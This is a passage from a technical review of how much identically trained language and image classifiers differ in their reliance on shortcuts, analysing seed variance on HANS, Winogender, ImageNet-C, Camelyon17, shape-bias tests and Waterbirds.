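If the pretraining seed had no effect, F would be about 1 on average. An estimate of the share of variance between individual runs that comes from pretraining is (F − 1)/(F + 19). The table lists this estimate alongside the published figures. For altered pairs that come in two versions, the table uses the version made from the same genres as the training data.

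| Test | F | Estimated share from pretraining | Rank correlation with ordinary MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same genres | 1.71 | 3% | – |
| MNLI, other genres | 20.18 | 49% | 0.11 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Negation | 19.62 | 48% | 0.17 |
| Antonyms | 15.46 | 42% | 0.05 |
| Length mismatch | 4.83 | 16% | 0.33 |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% | 0.40 |
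| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% | 0.18 |

F can be high even when models differ little. On MNLI pairs from other genres, it was above 20 even though all 100 models were within a point of each other. The estimated shares are rough because they come from only five pretrainings. For HANS, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 67%. D'Amour and colleagues warn that the data probably violate the assumptions of the F test, and they give the p-values only as a guide to scale. It is still fairly clear that both stages of training contributed, since runs from the same checkpoint differed too.

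Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. The confidence interval for its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was −0.14 to 0.27. It predicted robustness to spelling errors somewhat better, perhaps because classifying misspelled text is closer to the ordinary task.

Accuracies on the different stress tests were also only weakly correlated. The rank correlation between accuracy on HANS and accuracy on the suite's word-overlap test was only about 0.2, even though both tests concern overlap. A model that avoids one version of a shortcut may therefore still rely on another.

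In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times and fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on MNLI. Accuracy on the conflict pairs in HANS varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

Sellam and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same answer. Models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs and 88.3% of HANS conflict pairs. Models from different pretraining runs agreed on only 90.1% and 81.9%. They stress that the drop is larger on HANS, but disagreement rose by about 55% on both tests. A new pretraining seed therefore seems to increase differences between models generally, and the increase is larger in percentage points on HANS, where fine-tuned models already disagree more.

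### Gender as a shortcut

D'Amour and colleagues also tested for gender shortcuts on two tasks. The first is the sentence-similarity task from the previous section, in which the stress test compares "a doctor" with "a woman" and "a man". Here they repeat it for other professions. In the second, a model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. The test sentences come from Winogender, a set of templates in which one of the two people is named by profession. The rest of the sentence determines the answer, so the core feature is the meaning of the sentence, and the shortcut is the association between the profession and the pronoun's gender.

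For each model, the researchers measured how much its output for each profession depended on gender, then correlated this with the percentage of women in that profession in the United States. A correlation near zero means the model's gender associations do not follow the employment figures. Across the 100 models, correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 for pronouns. Performance on the ordinary tests varied much less. The models' similarity ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, and their accuracy on pronouns ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%.

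The range for pronouns is slightly wider than the range of 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier research found between different types of model. Models that did better on the ordinary task did not rely much more on gender (the rank correlation was 0.21 for similarity and 0.08 for pronouns), so strong gender associations were not necessary for good performance.

However, a correlation measures only how closely the pattern of associations follows the employment figures, not how large the associations are. A model whose ratings barely changed with gender could still score high if those small changes followed the employment figures. A separate analysis gives some evidence that the models also differ in the size of their associations. Among 20 fine-tunings of one checkpoint, the main pattern of disagreement accounted for 22% of the variation in similarity ratings. At the extremes of this pattern, some models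 rated pairs such as "man" and "nurse" or "woman" and "mechanic" as far less similar than other models did.

The F statistic was 9.66 for the gender correlation in sentence similarity and 7.91 for pronouns, so pretraining contributed an estimated share of about 30% and 26% of the variance, respectively. The five checkpoints also differed before any fine-tuning. Their overall scores on StereoSet, a test of how strongly language models favour stereotyped sentence completions, spanned 3.35 points. That was a wider range than among the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.

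Sellam and colleagues pretrained a model 25 times and found an even wider range on Winogender, from about 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy stayed near 62.6%, varying by 1.2 points. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, five times per checkpoint. The five-run averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 between checkpoints, compared with the 0.05 expected if the runs had been grouped at random. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining, but the design made this likely because fine-tuning could not change the pretrained weights.

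As a check, they trained 25 more classifiers on each of five checkpoints. One checkpoint had an unusually high average correlation of 0.571, compared with 0.368 for their baseline checkpoint (p = 0.009). That p-value is somewhat too low because they chose the comparison after seeing which checkpoint was unusual.

Sellam and colleagues used a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, of both the pretraining seeds and the test examples, and recalculates the result each time. It resamples both because a different set of either could change the conclusion. They demonstrated this by comparing two ways of training BERT on text with swapped pronouns, using professions as the test examples. The difference in gender correlation had a p-value of 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and 0.053 when they resampled only the professions. When they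 resampled both, the p-value was 0.132, which is too high to be good evidence of a difference.

### Evidence from newer language models

BERT processes a whole sentence at once, but most recent language models are decoders, which process text from left to right and learn to predict what comes next. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much the pretraining seed matters for decoders. They trained five sizes of a decoder called Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seeds changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

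Average performance was largely stable. On four multiple-choice tasks where the models did better than chance, only two of the 50 runs had accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were runs of the largest model, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

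and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, this means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Scores on three tests of gender bias or grammatical gender also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias, since some of the tests are small or contain poor items. Winogender, which covers 60 occupations, may be unreliable for the same reasons. The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for the limited number of occupations but cannot correct for badly written test sentences.

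PolyPythias concerns pretraining, and multi-seed tests of shortcut use in fine-tuned decoders are hard to find. The evidence on text classifiers therefore still comes mainly from BERT and its close relatives. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) has the same imbalance in its literature summary, which cites a study of BERT for the effect of seeds on fine-tuning, while its examples for decoders concern pretraining.

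Some recent studies come close to repeating the BERT experiment with decoders. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a decoder with 7 billion weights, on MNLI and tested it on HANS. A repeat would need this set-up, but the study examined the effect of training on generated examples. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained seven decoders, with between 2.7 and 32 billion weights, on just 32 examples from SNLI. Their average accuracy on HANS was between 49.9% and 57.1%, with reported margins of ±0.6 to ±5.5 points. Most had barely learned the task, with accuracy below 70% on SNLI itself, where guessing would give 50%. Their results therefore give little indication of how much fully trained decoders would differ in their use of shortcuts.

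Studies that fine-tune with several seeds have mostly measured things other than reliance on shortcuts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* found that even ordinary accuracy varies between seeds on some tasks. Its standard deviation over five seeds was about 4.3 points on one inference task but only 0.3 points on recognising duplicate questions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared three seeds per model to see whether randomness affects cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. It says such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

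## How much do identically trained image classifiers differ?

HANS isolates a few known shortcuts, but most multi-seed tests of image classifiers use collections of corrupted or unusual images. These tests can show that runs differ, but not why.

### Eighty ImageNet classifiers

In 2020 experiments reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same checkpoint. The BiT runs were not strictly identically trained, because ten initialized the newly added weights to zero, ten drew them from a uniform distribution and ten drew them from a Gaussian.

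The researchers tested both groups on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, a copy of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with simulated damage such as blur or snow. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation between runs, in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results use the most severe level of each kind of damage. The "chance limit" is the largest standard deviation that independent errors could produce, √(m(1 − m)/n).

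| Test | ResNet-50 | Chance limit | BiT | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 0.19 | 86.2 ± 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5 ± 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2 ± 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5 ± 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3 ± 0.2 | 0.20 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | – | 52.0 ± 0.5 | – |

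The small spread on undamaged images is typical. Le and Cao cite a 2021 experiment with another 50 ResNet-50 runs, in which the standard deviation was also 0.1 points. On pixelated images the spread was more than 20 times as large, and about 13 times the chance limit. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 runs would be about 11 points apart, on a test where the average run scored below 20%. Changes in brightness produced little variation beyond the chance limit.

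BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its runs varied less only on some of them. They varied less on pixelated images and more on images with altered contrast. Accuracy on each kind of damage was only weakly correlated with accuracy on undamaged images and on other kinds of damage. Every 95% confidence interval for these correlations included zero, but with 50 and 30 runs, such intervals extend about 0.3 and 0.4 to either side, so moderate correlations remain possible.

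BiT's accuracy on ObjectNet varied little between runs, but the permutation test indicated that the differences were systematic (p reported as 0.000), as it had for ResNet-50. The test showed no sign of systematic differences on ImageNet (p = 0.474). Runs with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher ObjectNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.47, confidence interval 0.13 to 0.71). The three ways of setting the initial weights could partly explain this correlation, if one of them produced better models on both tests.

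Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. But the runs made at least three times as many errors on ObjectNet. For ResNet-50, the disagreement rate was 66% of the error rate on ImageNet and 69% on ObjectNet, and for BiT it was 46% and 53%. Most of the increase in disagreement therefore matched the increase in errors, so the increase is weak evidence that the runs used different features.

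### Variation without a shortcut

Pixelation destroys fine texture, but the experiment did not test whether the runs it harmed most were those that relied most on texture. D'Amour and colleagues write that runs differing only in seed can encode distinct shortcuts, but their text experiments support that claim much better than their ImageNet experiments do.

Runs can differ on unfamiliar images even when none of them uses a shortcut. For example, the two-weight model of the first section could have a third weight, c, for an input feature that is 0 in every training example. The slope of the loss in c is then always 0, so ordinary gradient descent leaves c at its random initial value. If the feature is 1 in a new setting, it changes the score by c, which depends on the seed. The feature isn't a shortcut, because it never predicted the label in training.

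Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed such a theory in 2024 by analysing logistic regression. They found that, without pretraining, a model's behaviour on inputs outside the range of the training data can depend strongly on its initial weights. Jordan regards his 1,000 ImageNet runs as evidence that the theory also holds for neural networks, since the variance of true accuracy was 13 times as high on sketches as on ImageNet-V2. Severe pixelation may also take images outside the range of the training data, in which case much of the 2.4-point spread may have little to do with shortcuts.

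### Retinas and skin

The same study included ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The copies shared weights pretrained on ImageNet and differed only in their random initial weights at fine-tuning. The researchers scored them by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

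AUC varied more between models on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set (one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two models' calibration curves, which plot how often disease was present against the predicted probability. The curves nearly coincided for each of the four familiar camera types but differed clearly for the new one.

But the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. If errors were independent, the smaller sample alone would make the standard deviation about 3.6 times as large. As described, the test used to calculate the p-value accounts for uncertainty in each standard deviation but not for this inflation. Some of the extra variation may therefore be sampling noise.

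For the ten skin-condition models, accuracy had seemed to vary most on types II and IV. The permutation test for small groups left little of this standing:

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Even the result for type IV is weak evidence. Still, a developer using this test set would have judged some of the ten models less fair across skin types than others, though all were trained with the same procedure.

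### Tissue from a new hospital

Camelyon17 provides stronger evidence that identically trained classifiers differ on medical images. It belongs to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks whose test data come from different conditions than their training data. The model classifies small patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) attributes most of the difference between hospitals to how they stain and photograph the tissue.

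Across ten seeds, the *WILDS* models were consistently accurate on new patches from the training hospitals, but their accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Independent errors on a test set of 1,000 patches would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and the actual test set is far larger. Accuracy varied much less at another unseen hospital, used for validation, but this is partly because the researchers stopped each run where its accuracy there was highest. Because of the instability, *WILDS* asks for results from ten seeds for Camelyon17, compared with three for its other datasets.

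*Accuracy on the Line* reports that, among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. These models differed in architecture as well as seed, and the range remained wide after the researchers averaged each model over ten runs, so much of it must come from differences between kinds of model rather than between seeds.

In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), researchers froze a trained Camelyon17 network and retrained only the classifier on top. Ordinary retraining gave almost the same accuracy at the test hospital with every seed, so the variation between complete runs probably arises in the layers below. But when they trained a group of classifiers on the same frozen network to differ from one another, the accuracies ranged more widely than those of the ten complete runs. A single network can therefore contain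 the features for both a robust classifier and a fragile one.

Stain is the obvious candidate for a shortcut here, but researchers would need a contrastive test to confirm it, such as testing the classifier from each run on the same patch with two different stains.

### Shape against colour and texture

Direct evidence on how reliance on a particular visual cue varies between seeds goes back to *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which adapted an experiment on how children learn words. The researchers compared 15 copies of Inception, an ImageNet classifier, that had different initial weights. Each test used pictures of a probe object, an object of the same shape but another colour, and an object of the same colour but another shape. They defined shape bias as the share of probes that were closer to the shape match than to the colour match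 in the network's final layer.

| Test pictures | Mean shape bias | Standard deviation between runs | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 triples from psychology experiments | 62.8% | 4.9 points | 6.8 points |
| 30 triples from the web | 95.8% | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |

Ritter and colleagues conclude that shape bias varies greatly between seeds even though accuracy is almost identical. The chance limits in the last column, which their paper does not calculate, weaken that conclusion. A standard deviation of 3.7 points on 30 triples is about one triple, and neither observed spread exceeds what independent errors could produce. The limits assume that all triples are equally hard, so chance probably contributes less than they suggest. Some of the variation may therefore be real, but these results don't establish that.

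Ritter and colleagues also built 45 models on top of Inception networks, and each had nearly the same shape bias as the network beneath it. This shows that a model can inherit the shape bias measured on these pictures, but not that a network with a high score would also have a strong shape bias on other pictures.

Most later work compares classifiers' reliance on shape and texture, using the cue-conflict images from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Figures for the spread between seeds on these images are hard to find. As the nearest substitute, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compares its own results with earlier measurements of the same architectures. The shape shares for AlexNet, an early image classifier, were 25.3%, 26.9% and 28.2%. For ResNet-50 they were 19.5%, 22.1% and 22.1%.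 Hermann and colleagues suggest that differences in initial weights may explain the variation, although the training settings also differed.

Gaps of about 3 points are too small to be evidence of different preferences. The set contains about 1,200 images, and ResNet-50 identifies either the shape or the texture in only about 60% of them, or about 720. With a shape share of 19.5%, independent errors on those images could give a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points, so two runs with the same preference could easily differ by 3 points.

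Changing the training recipe had much larger effects. Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape share from 19.5% to 28.4% by training on the centre of each image instead of random crops. They raised it to 62.2% by combining colour changes, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training.

The scores also depend on how the images are made and how the answers are counted. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), every model's shape bias rose as the researchers made the background texture less prominent. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) lists two values for an ordinary ResNet-50, 17.8% in what it calls the full space and 22.2% in the partial space. That difference is larger than any gap between the separately trained models above. Seeds are therefore better compared within one study, where every run can be scored the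 same way, than across studies.

### Backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a more precise test of how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. The dataset sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, with 450 test images per class, and includes versions with altered backgrounds. Each object appears on a background from its own class in the Mixed-Same version, and on one from a randomly chosen class in Mixed-Rand. A model that ignores backgrounds should do equally well on both, so the gap in accuracy measures its reliance on them.

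With 4,050 images in each version, this gap can be measured precisely enough to compare runs. If a model got 80% of each version right and its errors were independent, the gap would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 percentage points. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the test more precise by pairing each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object at the same size and position, so that only the background changes.

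Researchers have mostly used the test to compare architectures and training sets, not seeds. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) comes close to the comparison needed here. It fine-tuned six architectures on four versions of ImageNet-9, with two seeds for each combination. Two of the architectures, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The 48 models were meant to cover a wide range of background reliance. Two runs are too few to measure the spread for any one combination well, but the 24 pairs together could give a reasonable estimate of how much background reliance varies between seeds.

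### Results from 2026 on newer models

Other recent work on newer image models includes seed checks, but usually to confirm that a reported score was not due to chance. Two of these checks used CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions. *MonoIR-RS* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on infrared images taken from above, with three seeds. Average recall, the share of searches that returned the right match near the top, was 11.88%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points across the seeds.

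*Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) found standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.83 points over three seeds for its own CLIP-type model. On a dataset with captions of a different style and length, two seeds differed by at most 1.53 points on any of six measures. This is modest evidence that results remain stable across seeds under distribution shift, but both checks measured retrieval, and neither put a shortcut in conflict with a core feature.

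*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) suggests that stability across seeds depends on the pretrained model. The study fine-tuned four pretrained image models on chest X-rays with three additional seeds each. For two of them, the standard deviation of AUC was at most 0.001. For CheXWorld, it was 0.014, and the new seeds averaged an AUC of 0.579, compared with 0.616 for the original seed. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, but they show that the original CheXWorld result was probably lucky.

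### Is the variation smaller than in text?

The largest spread between seeds for images here is 6.4 points, on Camelyon17, about half the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found for BERT on lexical-overlap conflict pairs. Small networks trained on a syntactic task can differ far more. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), runs of one architecture scored between 17% and 90% on a test of how they generalised. Those networks produced sentences instead of labels, so they are only loosely comparable to classifiers.

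Less sensitive tests explain at least part of the gap. Accuracy on ImageNet-C or ObjectNet is an average over many classes, each with its own cues, and averaging can hide most of the variation between runs, as it can in a single HANS score. If runs differed by 12 points on a tenth of the images and were equally accurate on the rest, overall accuracy would vary by 1.2 points. Waterbirds, which scores conflict examples separately, is closer to the test design that revealed the variation in BERT.

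There is some reason to expect a smaller spread for texture, though. Texture helps on ImageNet, perhaps because many of its classes are dog breeds with similar shapes. When Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape share to 62.2%, it was only 71.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version. A shortcut that improves in-distribution accuracy should appear in every run, as in D'Amour and colleagues' structural failures. This argument isn't conclusive, because among 16 strong architectures trained with the same settings, those with higher accuracy tended to rely more on shape. The argument is even weaker for backgrounds, which may add little when the object is clearly visible, so runs may differ more in how much they rely on them.

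## What does the Waterbirds benchmark show about variation between runs?

Waterbirds isolates one known shortcut, the background. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph in Caltech-UCSD Birds, a dataset labelled by species, and pasted onto a scene of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, so a model that used only the background would label 95% of training images correctly.

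The group sizes below come from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |

Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the correlation. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background gives no information about the label. Models are likely to misclassify waterbirds on land most often, since that group has the fewest training images. The group has 642 test images, so independent errors alone can give its accuracy a standard deviation of at most 2.0 percentage points. A clearly larger spread across runs would mean that the runs really differ.

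Papers also report average accuracy, but not all calculate it the same way. A comparison in *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) lists a standard model with 97.3% average accuracy and 72.6% worst-group accuracy. This would be impossible if every test image counted equally, because a 27.4% error rate in even the smallest group means 176 errors, which would limit the average to 97.0%. The average must therefore give more weight to the groups that are common in training. Liu and colleagues' averages are much lower, so the two sets of averages are not comparable. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on how the groups are weighted.

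### Standard training in four papers

Most papers that propose a remedy for shortcuts also report the result of standard training, which minimises the average loss. Two papers add to the figures above. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) tests a method that generates new backgrounds, and *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a small training set. All four results are for ResNet-50.

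| Source | Worst-group accuracy | Number of runs | Meaning of ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 64.9 ± 1.5 | not given with the results | standard deviation |
| Yadav and colleagues | 70.8 ± 0.5 | three | standard deviation |
| Pal and colleagues | 72.6 | not given with the results | no spread given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80.1 | three | no spread given |

A standard error, unlike a standard deviation, measures how uncertain the average is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which would be 0.3 points for Yadav and colleagues' three runs. Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation would make the runs look more alike than they are, and the reverse mistake would make them look less alike.

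Both spreads are within the independent-error limit, which is 1.9 points at a mean of 64.9% and 1.8 points at 70.8%. So there is no sign that runs within a paper differ in how much they rely on the background on the ordinary version of Waterbirds. Small real differences could still exist, since three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Results differ far more between papers. The highest mean is 15 points above the lowest, ten times the larger of the two standard deviations. Results for methods designed to reduce reliance on the background also differ between papers, though less. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, scores 87.2 ± 1.3 in Liu and colleagues' table and 91.6 ± 1.3 in Yadav and colleagues'. The ± in a paper covers only what varied between that paper's own runs, so it cannot be used to judge whether one laboratory's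 result is better than another's.

### When no training image breaks the correlation

Liu and colleagues also trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background. This version has the same number of training images (4,795) and the same test group sizes as the original. Worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 64.9% to 46.4%, and its standard deviation rose from 1.5 to 6.9 points.

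We would expect a rise like this from the two-weight model in the first section, where a few exceptions were enough to break the tie between the core feature and the shortcut. The ordinary version of Waterbirds has 240 such exceptions, which can break the tie in every run, but the 100% version has none.

At a mean of 46.4%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. The observed standard deviation is 6.9 points, about 3.5 times that limit. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of at least 6.6 points. Even if there were only three runs, independent errors would produce a spread this large less than once in 100,000 attempts.

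It is less certain that the spread grew, because the estimate for the 95% version is also rough. If there were three runs of each kind, with normally distributed scores and equal true spreads, the measured spreads would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 9% of the time. With five runs of each, this would happen about 1% of the time.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the background is responsible. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of network on the bird alone, with the background removed. Worst-group accuracy was 85.6 ± 0.4 for the 95% version and 83.0 ± 0.5 for the 100% version. So the runs were almost equally good at recognising birds without a background, and differed widely only when a perfectly predictive background was available. Even with three runs of each kind, spreads as different as 0.5 and 6.9 would occur only about 1% of the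 time if the true spreads were equal.

The drop in the mean is harder to interpret than the spread, because the two test sets do not seem to contain the same images. Liu and colleagues also tested CLIP without training it on Waterbirds, by matching each image to a written description of the classes. With the same images and descriptions, CLIP should score the same on both versions, but it scored 41.6% on the 95% version and 47.9% on the 100% version. If the descriptions were the same, the test images must differ, perhaps because the birds were pasted onto new backgrounds. CLIP's higher score suggests that the 100% version has an easier test set, so removing the exceptions may have lowered the mean by more than 18.5 points.

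The averages allow a rough estimate of accuracy on the other conflict group. Half of the test images are conflict examples. If each image counts equally, accuracy on them must be at least twice the average accuracy minus 100%, because accuracy on the agreeing images cannot exceed 100%. Conflict accuracy was therefore at least 81% in the 95% version and at least 50% in the 100% version. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, accuracy on landbirds on water was at least 86% in the 95% version. In the 100% version it was probably between 50% and 57%, assuming that the model got at least 95% of agreeing images right. The 184 exceptions among landbirds therefore seem to have been more effective than the 56 among waterbirds, though landbirds also benefit from being three times as common in training.

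### Is the widening general?

Other methods trained on the same two versions do not consistently show the wider spread, though they should if the missing exceptions caused it. Of the eleven methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison, including standard training, six had a larger spread on the 100% version and five had a smaller one. The root-mean-square spread (the square root of the average variance) across all eleven was 3.7 points on the 95% version and 3.8 on the 100% version.

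One of these methods, upweighting, is nearly the same as standard training on the 100% version. It gives each group in the training data equal total weight. When every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the only groups are the two classes, so upweighting only corrects for the greater number of landbirds. It adds no information that the background is unreliable, yet worst-group accuracy was 56.4 ± 2.3, with a spread close to the chance limit. GroupDRO, which also had only the two classes to work with, scored 56.5 ± 1.4. An ambiguous training set therefore seems to allow a wide spread but not guarantee one. Part of the spread under standard training may come from an interaction with class imbalance. If some runs favour the more common answer, "landbird", more than others do, they will be less accurate on waterbirds.

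Other experiments without conflict examples gave similar results. Pal and colleagues trained only on the agreeing groups of Waterbirds and of CelebA, a large set of photographs of celebrities' faces. One CelebA task is to predict blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, and another is to predict attractiveness, as judged by annotators, with smiling as the shortcut. Liu and colleagues also used Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with six kinds of background. In its "many-to-many" versions, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and appear on a different pair in the test. The table gives results for standard training.

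| Training data without conflict examples | Worst-group accuracy | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' version | 46.4 ± 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Waterbirds, Pal and colleagues' version | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 1.7 |
| CelebA, hair and gender | 27.5 ± 4.3 | 3.3 |
| CelebA, attractiveness and smiling | 15.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, easy | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, medium | 52.7 ± 2.9 | 0.9 |
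| Spawrious many-to-many, hard | 50.7 ± 1.0 | 0.9 |

All the ± figures are standard deviations, and neither paper gives the number of runs with its results. The chance limit for hair and gender assumes that the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set. No other spread in the table is as large as 6.9 points, but most of the others are somewhat above their chance limits, which suggests modest real differences between runs. These differences are clearest for attractiveness in CelebA and for the medium version of Spawrious.

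Pal and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment is the closest to a repetition, but it does not show the same instability. Unlike the earlier work, it used images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and no data augmentation. Their models were right on only about a quarter of the worst group, so they followed the background most of the time. Runs that nearly all follow the same shortcut can differ less, as with the older language model ESIM on HANS. Liu and colleagues' models were right about half the time, so some runs could rely more on the bird and others more on the scenery. Pal and colleagues do not report a matching spread for the 95% version under the same conditions, so their experiment cannot show whether the spread widened.

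One method, Just Train Twice (JTT), did vary widely in both papers when there were no conflict examples. JTT trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the training images the first model got wrong. On ordinary Waterbirds, those images are meant to be mostly birds on the wrong background. If there are no such birds, they are whatever images the first model happened to get wrong, and the second round amplifies these chance errors. JTT's standard deviation was 1.0 points on Liu and colleagues' 95% version, 5.5 on their 100% version, and 6.6 in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

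Runs can disagree even when the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut. In MNLI, about 11% of the examples that bear on the word-overlap rule contradict it, a larger share than in ordinary Waterbirds. Yet the spread of the 100 BERT runs on the lexical-overlap conflict pairs in HANS was about 19 times the chance limit. One possible explanation is that a model can accommodate half of those exceptions with a rule about negation. Agreement between runs probably depends on how strongly the exceptions push a model towards the core feature, which a simple count does not measure.

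### What else moves the score?

Some experimental choices affect every run in a paper equally. They shift the average without widening the spread, and can explain why results differ by 15 points between papers. Other choices vary from run to run, so they contribute to the reported ± and can be mistaken for an effect of the seed.

Worst-group accuracy can vary with the choice of pretrained weights. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's version of ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 70.2% on the 95% version of Waterbirds and 48.8% on the 100% version, compared with 64.9% and 46.4% for their standard model. Every run in such an experiment normally starts from the same pretrained weights, so the reported spread does not include the effect of this choice.

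Hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, also matter. Liu and colleagues tried three learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and two strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights, and kept the best combination for each method they compared. Another laboratory that tried a different set of values would probably settle on different ones. Seemingly minor settings can have large effects. Yadav and colleagues begin their final stage of training with two passes in which all groups count equally, before GroupDRO starts giving more weight to the worst-performing groups. Leaving out those two passes lowered their score by about 4.8 points.

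The choice of training images can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues trained on subsets containing 10% of Waterbirds. In three of these, they kept each group's size fixed and varied only the images. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for randomly chosen images, 64.0% for easy ones and 52.2% for difficult ones. Drawing a new subset or pasting new backgrounds for each run therefore adds variation beyond that caused by the seed.

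Early stopping, by contrast, can make a separate choice for every run. Liu and colleagues stopped training their own method where worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, which they say they did for a fair comparison with earlier work. The validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land. If a model gets about half of them right, independent errors can give the accuracy estimate a standard deviation of up to 4.3 points. If one checkpoint is truly 5 points better than another and their estimates have independent errors of that size, the worse checkpoint would score higher about one time in five. Two runs that developed in almost the same way could therefore stop at different points and receive different scores. If the standard runs were also stopped this way, some of the 6.9 points may reflect the choice of checkpoint.

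This procedure also uses information that standard training is supposed to lack, because calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing the background of every validation image. The validation set for Liu and colleagues' 100% version contains all four groups, even though the training set contains only two. Selecting a model on that validation set therefore favours models that rely less on the background, even though the training loss does not. In Pal and colleagues' version, neither the training set nor the validation set has conflict examples, so selecting a checkpoint on the validation set cannot favour models that rely on the bird. That may be one reason their standard models did so much worse, and the smaller images may be another.

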